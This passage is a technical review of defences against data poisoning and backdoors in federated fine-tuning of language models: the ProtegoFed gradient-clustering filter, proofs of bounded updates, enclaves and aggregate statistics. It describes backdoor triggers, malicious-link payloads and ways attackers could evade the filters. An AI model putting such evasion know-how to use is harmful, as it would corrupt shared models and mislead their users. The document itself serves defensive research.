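On its own, South would treat its 70 poisoned samples as the normal ones. The server groups 1.1 with 0.9 and returns a global centroid of 1.0. When South clusters its data again, the global centroid falls in the smaller cluster, so South keeps its 30 clean samples and deletes the other 70.

For step 3, the client measures separation by the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance from the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster, the point scores

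(b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8. If the average score is below 0.2 for one clustering algorithm and below 0.4 for the other, the client rejects the clusters as not real and treats all its samples as clean. Without a rule like this, every client would find two clusters and delete one of them, even if none of its samples were poisoned.

### Why the gradients differ

In the tests, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, so all poisoned samples pushed the model towards the same words. Clean answers vary, so they push it in many directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that mapping many inputs to one output shows up mainly in the low frequencies, and that the model learns this mapping faster than it learns ordinary answers.

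It isn't clear how much the frequency transform contributes. For a gradient with two entries, the transform given in the paper is

(a, b) → ((a + b) / √2, (a − b) / √2)

The gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.83 apart. The transform turns them into (2.83, 1.41) and (2.83, −1.41), which are also 2.83 apart. Because the transform only rotates the data, it preserves the distances and angles between gradients with any number of entries. A clustering method that uses distances or angles should therefore find the same groups without it. The transform could help if the client then discarded some frequencies, but the paper's equations keep them all.

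The choice of parameters matters. In one test, ProtegoFed found all the poisoned samples with parameters from the last of 32 layers, 82% with the corresponding parameters from a middle layer, and 28% with those from the first. LoRA, the fine-tuning method used here, adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to each chosen part of the model. Only B's gradients worked well. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values of A. A simpler explanation is that A's gradient is a multiple of B, which starts at zero, so A's gradient should be zero for every sample before training.

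The filter runs before the first round, when the model has not yet learned the trigger from the clients' data, so it avoids the main problem with relabelling. But if the organisation that supplied the original model had already planted the same backdoor, the poisoned samples might require little change to the model, and their gradients could look quite different.

### The main test

Zhao and colleagues used 25 clients with similar data and poisoned 10% of each client's samples. They tested four attacks on four question-answering datasets. The triggers were meaningless fragments such as "cf" (BadNets), a sentence about a 3D film, words in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The table gives the results for one dataset, WebQA, under BadNets.

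| Defence | Accuracy on clean questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.36% | 98.08% |
| Krum | 45.32% | 96.75% |
| Median | 46.70% | 97.29% |
| FreqFed | 43.95% | 98.23% |
| FoundationFL | 44.49% | 89.71% |
| GraCeFul, run by each client | 43.95% | 79.72% |
| ProtegoFed | 45.37% | 0.00% |

ProtegoFed reduced the attack success rate to 0.00% in all 16 combinations and found every poisoned sample in 14 of them. Clean accuracy was never more than one percentage point lower than without a defence.

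Its worst result was on WebQA with trigger words in several parts of the prompt, where it found 92% of the poisoned samples and had an F1 score of 82.71%. The F1 score combines recall, the share of poisoned samples found, with precision, the share of deleted samples that were poisoned. These figures imply a precision of about 75%, so about a quarter of the deleted samples were clean. The remaining poison made up less than 1% of the original data and did not produce a working backdoor. But this attack was weak even without a defense, with a success rate of only 21%.

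Existing defences sometimes worked against interspersed poison, but ProtegoFed was the only method that worked in every combination. On FreebaseQA, GraCeFul also found every poisoned sample and reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0.00%, without any exchange between clients. On the NQ dataset, the median cut the success rate of the biblical-style attack from 99% to 9%. This result would not be expected from the algebra of a common shift, and the paper does not explain it.

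It also reduced the attack success rate to zero in tests on nine language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Precision varied more. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, an F1 score of 68% and a recall of 95% imply that almost half of the deleted samples were clean.

All published results on ProtegoFed seem to come from its developers. Their study of interspersed poison supports the claim that the threat is serious, but it did not test ProtegoFed.

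### Deleting samples or repairing them

ProtegoFed corrects poisoned data by deleting samples, not by relabelling them. Each client trains on the cluster that contains the global centroid. The paper's abstract says that the method "detects, removes, and even purifies" poisoned data, but no step of the algorithm rewrites a question or an answer.

ONION, one of the methods in the comparison, tries to repair the text by removing suspicious words. On WebQA under BadNets, it cut clean accuracy from 46% to 10% and left the attack success rate at 95%. It often removed the wrong words and made the questions meaningless, and it might remove only one word of a multi-word trigger.

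An honest organisation could improve on the filter by reviewing the flagged samples by hand. If ProtegoFed flagged 20 of its 200 samples, an employee could read them, restore any clean ones, such as rare samples flagged by mistake, and delete the malicious links from the others. The paper does not test such a review, which might take too long for a company with millions of conversations.

### Unevenly spread poison

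In practice, some clients will have more poisoned samples than others. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned a random 0% to 40% of each client's samples, ProtegoFed still found at least 98% of the poisoned samples. In a harder test, where some clients had more poisoned than clean samples, clients found nearly all of the poisoned samples with the global centroid, but only about half without it.

However, the filter deleted more clean data in these tests. In the hardest test, recall on NQ was 98% but the F1 score was 68%, so about half of the data the clients deleted was clean.

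In another experiment, most clients were badly affected. In 40% of the clients, 10% of the data was poisoned. In the other 60%, 70% of the data was poisoned, and these clients formed two equal groups, each with its own trigger and malicious output. The table shows what the global centroid added.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Local clustering only | 11.09% | 22.68% |
| With the global centroid | 98.76% | 99.58% |

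This result is impressive, but it depends on the poison coming from two different attackers. The centroids probably formed one clean cluster with 40% of the clients and two poisoned clusters with 30% each, so the clean cluster was the largest. If all the badly affected clients had shared the same trigger and output, their cluster would have contained 60% of the centroids. The global centroid would then have been poisoned, and clients would have deleted their clean samples and kept the poisoned ones.

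Clean data also made up the majority overall. If the clients are equally large, the poisoned share is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ProtegoFed fails when most of the data at every client are poisoned. They consider this unlikely because so much poison would damage the model's normal answers and reveal the attack.

As described, the experiments mainly vary how much poison each client has, so they provide less evidence about clean data that differ between clients. If an organisation's legitimate questions are unlike everyone else's, the global centroid might match only a few of its samples, causing it to delete the rest. The rule for low silhouette scores gives some protection, but not if the unusual questions form a clear cluster.

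### What the filter costs

When no client had poisoned samples, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Krum lowered accuracy much more in the EnCAgg tests without an attack, although those tests used images.

The filter is also fast. In the timing test on WebQA, the first clustering took the clients 12.43 seconds, the server's clustering took 0.07 seconds and the final local step took 0.39 seconds. Together, these steps took about 1% of the time needed for 100 rounds of training. The whole run was shorter than without the filter because the clients had fewer samples left to train on.

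ProtegoFed's filter needs no more memory than training does. A client that joins later can use the existing global centroid, and one that leaves has already cleaned the data that influenced the model. Computing a separate gradient for each sample would be harder on a phone, but ProtegoFed is meant for organisations.

### Malicious clients and adaptive attackers

A malicious client can skip the filter and send a false centroid. Zhao and colleagues tested both at once by having malicious clients send the average of their poisoned samples as their centroid and then train on all of those samples. The honest clients used ProtegoFed as intended, and 10% of each one's samples were poisoned.

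The false centroids did little to hinder detection. Even when 40% of clients were malicious, honest clients found 99.49% of their poisoned samples, because their centroids still formed the largest cluster. But the malicious clients' updates planted the backdoor, with an attack success rate of about 40%.

Adding FreqFed on the server reduced this to zero. FreqFed had failed in the main test because every client's update carried the backdoor. Once the honest clients had cleaned their data, only the malicious updates carried it, and FreqFed could detect this minority. The two defences therefore depend on each other when both threats are present.

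Like the other filters on the server, FreqFed conflicts with secure aggregation, and attackers got past it in some of the earlier tests with privacy noise. A more careful attacker could also send a centroid close enough to the honest ones to join their cluster and pull the global centroid slightly towards the poison. The paper tested only a cruder attack. Checking that a client ran the filter would require a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware.

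An outsider who only plants samples can also adapt. ProtegoFed looks for samples that all push towards the same output, so Zhao and colleagues tried poisoned samples in which one trigger led to four different outputs. ProtegoFed's recall fell to 62% and its F1 score to 38%. But the attack hardly worked, succeeding 0.75% of the time without ProtegoFed and 0.05% with it. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker must choose between a backdoor that works and one that the filter misses.

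This is plausible, but one experiment on one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. The four main attacks used different triggers but the same malicious sentence, which is probably the easiest case for a method that looks for similar gradients. An attacker might instead want the model to recommend a certain product whenever someone mentions a certain illness, and could word every recommendation differently. It is an open question whether the gradients of such samples would still form a cluster.

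### What the centroid discloses

The centroid also gives the server some information about the client's data. Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not correspond to any real sample, and they send only this average because researchers have reconstructed samples from gradients. Xu and colleagues avoided exchanging even average features in FedCorr, because these might help someone recover information about the raw data.

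Anyone can reverse the frequency transform, so the server can turn a centroid back into the average gradient of the client's largest cluster. For an organisation with 180 similar samples, this is an average over 180 gradients and covers only a small part of the model. It probably reveals no more than the update the client would send in ordinary federated learning.

Secure aggregation makes the difference larger, because the server would otherwise see no individual client's values. ProtegoFed needs the separate centroids because the server must cluster them before averaging the right ones. If the server received only their sum, the global centroid in the three-hospital example would be (1.1 + 0.9 + 9.0) / 3 = 3.7 instead of 1.0. That value is still closer to the clean samples, but if two of the three hospitals were badly poisoned, it would be about 6.3, closer to the poisoned samples.

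## Verifying hidden data with proofs, enclaves and aggregate statistics

When clients clean their own data, the rest of the federation has to trust them to do it properly. Some checks are possible without the server reading anyone's records. A client can attach a cryptographic proof to its hidden update, approved code can examine samples inside protected hardware, and the server can collect combined statistics about all the clients' data. These checks establish different things, but none establishes that a label is correct.

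### Proving that a hidden update is short

Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates and prove to the server that they did. They can prove it with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about the number.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, add such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. In outline, a norm limit B works like this:

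1. The client trains, clips its update to B and rounds the entries to whole numbers.
2. It sends a commitment to each entry. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, because it hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
3. It proves that the committed entries obey the limit. Depending on the rule, this means that every entry lies between −B and B, or that the sum of their squares is at most B².
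4. The server checks the proof against the commitments.

Anyone can add up the commitments without opening them, which makes them compatible with the masks of secure aggregation.

The arithmetic is modular, so the proof must also rule out numbers that wrap around. Suppose calculations are modulo 101 and an update's length can be at most 5. The update (3, 4) has a sum of squares of 25, so it is exactly at the limit and passes. The update (10, 1) is about twice as long, but its sum of squares is 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so a check of the sum alone would accept it. If the client also has to prove that each entry lies between −5 and 5, the update is rejected because 10 is out of range.

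A model with a million parameters needs a million of these range proofs. RoFL combines them using Bulletproofs, and the size of the combined proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of range proofs, so going from a thousand parameters to a million roughly doubles it. The commitments probably cause more traffic than the proof. If each takes 32 bytes, a million of them take 32 MB, eight times as much as the same update in ordinary 4-byte numbers. Lycklama and colleagues also reduce the number of checks by adjusting the training, and report that RoFL scales to models as large as those in real deployments.

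Lycklama and colleagues chose norm limits because clients can prove efficiently that they comply with them. Rules that compare clients with one another, such as the median, would require general-purpose cryptography among all the clients, which they consider too demanding to be practical. In their tests, a norm limit stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round by scaling up its update. It was much less effective when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style. A model has to memorise rare examples to handle them, and few honest clients have data that would correct a false one.

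### Letting clients check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of rules. The server publishes a test, Valid(u), and an update u passes if Valid(u) = 1. The server can choose any test that checks a single update using additions and multiplications with public parameters. FLTrust's comparison of directions would probably qualify if the server published its own update for the clients to compare theirs with.

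EIFFeL relies on secret sharing. Suppose one client's update is 5 and another's is 4. The first client picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, say 5 + 3x, and gives four other clients one value each, taken at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second client does the same with 4 + 2x.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first update | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Shares of the second update | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
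| Sum | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |

One share says nothing about where a line starts, but any two shares determine it. Each holder adds up its two shares and sends the server the result. The sums lie on the line 9 + 5x, so the server learns that the total is 9 without learning the 5 or the 4. If one holder falsely reports 30 instead of 24, the other three points still lie on a line, and the server can identify the false one. (The real protocol uses modular arithmetic here too.)

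In each round, a client splits both its update and a proof of Valid(u) = 1 into shares for the other clients. These clients check the proof together under the server's supervision, and then add up only the shares of updates that passed. To withstand m malicious clients, EIFFeL uses curves that need m + 1 shares to reconstruct. The error correction works as long as

3m + e < n

where n is the number of shares and e the number that never arrive. With 100 shares, the server can cope with 33 malicious holders if nobody drops out, or with 30 if nine others do.

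Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. It was as accurate as a model trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. Larger models could require clients to send too much data, because every share is as long as the update. For a model with a million parameters, a client with 99 recipients would send about 400 MB per round, even at 4 bytes per number, which is feasible for a hospital but hardly for a phone.

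EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues the round. A protocol that only detects them has to abandon the round, so one malicious client could stop the training by cheating every time. ACORN, another protocol with input checks, has a version that removes invalid updates and a simpler one, ACORN-detect, that only detects them. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a newer protocol for the same task and uses ACORN as its baseline, explains that ACORN-detect cannot guarantee a result.

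ACORN's checks are zero-knowledge proofs. They make the rest of the protocol more demanding because they require modular arithmetic over a large range of numbers, according to *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating secure aggregation. OLYMPIA's own version of ACORN omits the checks, so its timings do not show how much time they add.

### Why a valid proof does not make a label true

EIFFeL guarantees that the server learns only that Valid(u) = 1 and what the sum reveals. It also guarantees that the sum includes the update of every honest client, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define as one that follows the protocol and whose update passes the test. A hospital that has unknowingly collected six poisoned records normally meets this definition, so its poisoned update is included in the sum.

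A proof of training would establish more. The client would first commit to its dataset and then prove that the approved training program, run on exactly these data, produces the update it sends. Clinic A from the first example, which returned 21.00 without using any data, could no longer do this. But it could invent a record. If the model y = wx starts at w = 1, the step size is 0.1 and the loss is (wx − y)², one training step on the sample (1, 101) gives

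w = 1 − 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 101) = 21

The training and the proof are both correct. The federation could add a rule that inputs must lie between 0 and 1 and labels between 0 and 3. One step could then raise w to at most 1.4. Proofs of training help when combined with such limits, because together they can force a malicious client to attack through plausible data instead of arbitrary updates.

A proof covers only the calculation, so it cannot show whether a patient really had the disease. In the earlier example, the client holding the samples (1, 3) and (1, 1) could produce a valid proof whether the 3 was an attack, a typing error or an honest disagreement. Digital signatures could help a little. If a laboratory machine signed each measurement, the client could prove where the number came from, but not that the doctor's diagnosis was right. Signatures would help even less with conversations that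 an outsider has poisoned, because those conversations really did come from a user.

Proofs might be more useful for enforcing a client-side filter. A malicious client could skip ProtegoFed, the filter described earlier, but the server would notice if it required proof that the client ran the filter and trained only on the samples that passed. The proof of filtering and the proof of training would have to refer to the same committed dataset. Otherwise the client could filter 300 clean records and train on 300 others.

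The main obstacle is probably the amount of computation the proofs require. Checking the length of an update takes about one multiplication per parameter, while training a fully connected network takes roughly three per parameter for every sample. Proving five passes over 300 samples would therefore cover about 4,500 times as many multiplications as proving the length, and a proof of the filter would add to that.

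### Running a filter inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets another party run the filter on a client's data without being able to read the data. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's operator cannot read it. In a step called attestation, the processor also signs a digest of the code loaded into the enclave. The client can compare this digest with that of the published code before sending any data.

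Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe Google's design. A central enclave, the ledger, holds the keys to all the data:

1. The client receives the ledger's attestation, a public key and an access policy. The policy states which programs may process the data, how often they may do so and what they may release.
2. The client checks the attestation and the policy, encrypts its data and uploads them together with the policy.
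3. A program in another enclave asks the ledger for the decryption key. The ledger checks that the policy allows this program, and records the use.
4. The program passes encrypted results to the next step or releases a final result, normally a total with enough noise for differential privacy.

The client only has to check the ledger, which then checks everything else. The operator also publishes the approved programs and policies in a public, tamper-evident log, so outsiders can see what may be done with the data.

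The design lets clients either compute their updates as usual and leave only the aggregation to the enclaves, or upload encrypted samples and have the enclaves do the training as well. Only the second option gives a filter access to individual samples. It abandons the idea that data never leave the client, so Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) propose in *Federated Learning in Practice* to define federated learning by the client's control over its data instead of the data's location.

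This option would remove two weaknesses of client-side filters. A malicious client could not skip the filter or train on other samples, because the enclave would filter and train on the same upload. The enclave could also compare samples from different clients. With the records of all ten hospitals from the earlier example, it might identify the 30 patients with the rare disease as a group and keep their labels. Daly and colleagues note that access policies could permit training methods that combine data from several clients.

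### What is in use and what is only possible

By October 2025, Google was using enclaves in production to compute statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model inside an enclave reads individual uploads before the results are combined. In the paper's example, the model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and analysts see only the approximate share of each topic. The model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, runs on ordinary processors with enclave support.

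This is technically quite close to a poison filter, because a model that can label a transcript "work meeting" could also label a training sample "suspicious". But the deployed system produces statistics, and nobody trains on the transcripts.

| Use of enclaves | Status |
|---|---|
| Statistics about data from many devices | in production at Google |
| Classifying each upload with a language model first | in production at Google |
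| Training large models on uploaded samples | prototype architecture |
| Joint training by several institutions | possible future application |
| Filtering poisoned samples before training | suggested by the design, but not among its listed uses |

Meta uses enclaves for statistics as well. In its *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the client checks the digest of the running code and the settings the enclave started with, and verifies that the encryption key comes from the enclave.

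Ordinary federated learning on phones, by contrast, has been in production for years. Daly and colleagues report that Google had trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. They put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters. Enclaves could handle far larger models, but security features are less mature on graphics processors than on CPUs. Cheu and colleagues were still working on using them for language models with more than 20 billion parameters. Gradient-based filters like ProtegoFed, which its developers tested on models with up to 70 billion parameters, would need such hardware too.

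### The limits of trust in hardware

An enclave replaces trust in the operator with trust in the processor's manufacturer. According to Eichner and colleagues, the privacy guarantee holds if either the hardware works as promised or nobody on the operator's side tries to exploit its failure. They exclude physical attacks on the machine, flaws in the processor and side channels, which are indirect clues such as running time, message length or patterns of memory access. AMD's memory encryption, for example, lets an operator see whether the value at an address has changed. Cheu and colleagues say their production system does not yet protect against side channels either.

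A poison filter could add side channels. If it examined suspicious samples more thoroughly, the operator might infer from the running time which clients had uploaded them. An enclave failure would also do more damage than in ordinary federated learning, because an enclave that trains on samples holds patients' records, not just model updates.

Attestation covers the server's code but not the clients' data. Eichner and colleagues note that few phones and similar devices have suitable enclaves. A malicious client can therefore upload invented samples. The filter has to recognise them by their content, as it would on the client.

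### Choosing the filter in advance and reviewing its mistakes

When the client uploads its data, the access policy fixes the permitted programs and privacy limits. This protects the client, but operators often don't know what to look for until a model has misbehaved.

In Google's system, Cheu and colleagues let analysts supply the language model's instructions later, without naming them in the policy. This is safe for privacy because the model reads one upload at a time, the enclave clears its memory afterwards, and the noise on the final totals hides any single upload. A filter that judged each upload separately could probably be supplied later too. Eichner and colleagues would also allow such a step to use information from other clients if differential privacy already protected that information, so the filter could perhaps use a noisy version of ProtegoFed's global centroid. A filter that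 directly compared different clients' samples would have to be part of the approved code from the start.

An attacker can run a published filter on their own computer and adjust the poisoned samples until they pass. Keeping the filter's instructions secret avoids this, but then the clients don't know which of their samples it will reject, or whether it treats samples of rare diseases fairly.

Nobody at the server can look at the rejected samples, so if the filter discards six of clinic B's 300 records, the operator cannot tell whether all six were poisoned or whether three were poisoned and three came from patients with a rare disease. A noisy total for the whole federation reveals even less. The enclave could return each clinic's rejected records to that clinic alone for staff to review, but the policy would have to permit this extra output.

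Correcting a mistake may also be impossible, because the policy limits how often a program may use an upload, and nobody can decrypt the data once the ledger deletes the old keys. An engineer who discovers after a month that the filter removed the wrong records may be unable to filter the same data again.

### Finding faults without seeing examples

Engineers can also use aggregate statistics to look for faults in the data as a whole. In federated analytics, each client runs a calculation on its own data, and engineers see only the combined result. They could learn, for instance, how often each label occurs or how many words are missing from the model's vocabulary. These statistics can show that something is wrong but often don't identify the problem.

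In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) used federated learning with client-level differential privacy to train models that produce artificial examples. They tested the idea on two simulated software faults.

The first experiment used questions and answers by about 342,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. The fault joined the first two words of some sentences, so "I have" became a single unknown word. One model learned to write sentences, and another learned to spell words missing from the vocabulary. The table shows how often unknown words occurred in training, and how many of the spelling model's 20 most likely unknown words were joined words.

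| Sentences with the fault | Unknown words | Joined words among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.52% | 0 |
| 1% | 6.63% | 0 |
| 10% | 7.60% | 9 |
| all | 17.89% | 20 |

When 10% of the training sentences were faulty, an engineer would recognise the problem immediately from the list. When 1% were faulty, the list contained only normal programming terms such as "regex", although more than a million of the 136 million sentences were affected. A longer list might have revealed the fault. At the 10% rate, "i have" had a probability of 0.8%, and a tenth of that would put it below the twentieth word, but perhaps not far below.

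In the second experiment, Augenstein and colleagues imagined a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A faulty update swapped black and white on half of the phones. They trained two image generators, one for users whose handwriting the app read well and one for those whose handwriting it read badly. Comparing the two sets of artificial images made the fault obvious.

An image generator of this kind is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so the clients trained it, with clipping and noise, while the server trained the generator.

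The simulation gave no meaningful privacy because it had only 3,400 users, ten of whom took part in each round. With 1,000 participants per round, the operator could add 100 times as much noise to the sum and still have the same amount in the average. Augenstein and colleagues calculate that this would give an ε between 1.5 and 2.4 with two million users. They tested whether the generators still worked with this much noise in the average, but not at the larger scale.

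### Why rare poison stays hidden

Both faults were accidental, and both raised a metric that engineers normally monitor. A backdoor usually doesn't, because the model handles ordinary inputs well and predicts the poisoned labels for the poisoned samples. Its performance therefore isn't noticeably worse on those samples or on the clients that hold them, and the engineers would have no obvious way to choose the data for a second generator.

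Differential privacy makes poison harder to detect when only a few clients hold it. The same inequality limits how much one client can change the model and how much that client's poison can change what an engineer sees. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one client's poison can raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most 2.7%, however engineers design the alarm. With five poisoned clients, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits detection.

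However, noise does not explain the missed fault in the text experiment. The ε was 9.22, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 10,000. The average user had about 400 sentences, so a fault in 1% of them affected about four sentences per user and was present on most phones. It went unnoticed because other unknown words were more common. A generator that reproduces the data accurately seldom produces rare samples, and Augenstein and colleagues point out that image generators may omit rare kinds altogether. They list the smallest detectable share of faulty data as an open question.

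Interspersed poison could therefore be easier to find with a simple count than with a generator. The first application Eichner and colleagues describe for their enclaves is a private count of items nobody has listed in advance. Suppose that 10,000 phones report the closing sentences of the answers in their training data, and that the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 14. If 600 phones hold answers with the same invitation to click a malicious link, it will appear in the results with a count near 600, and anyone who reads it will recognize it as poison. If only three phones hold such answers, the noise will hide them, and the system would probably not release the sentence.

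The same count works poorly when there are only a few institutions. With ten companies, it cannot exceed ten, so the noise would hide an invitation present in every company's data. Counting individual records would help, since 30 poisoned records at each company would add up to 300, but noise of this size would then protect only single records, not a company's whole dataset. The count also finds only repeated sentences, so an attacker could evade it by wording each invitation differently.
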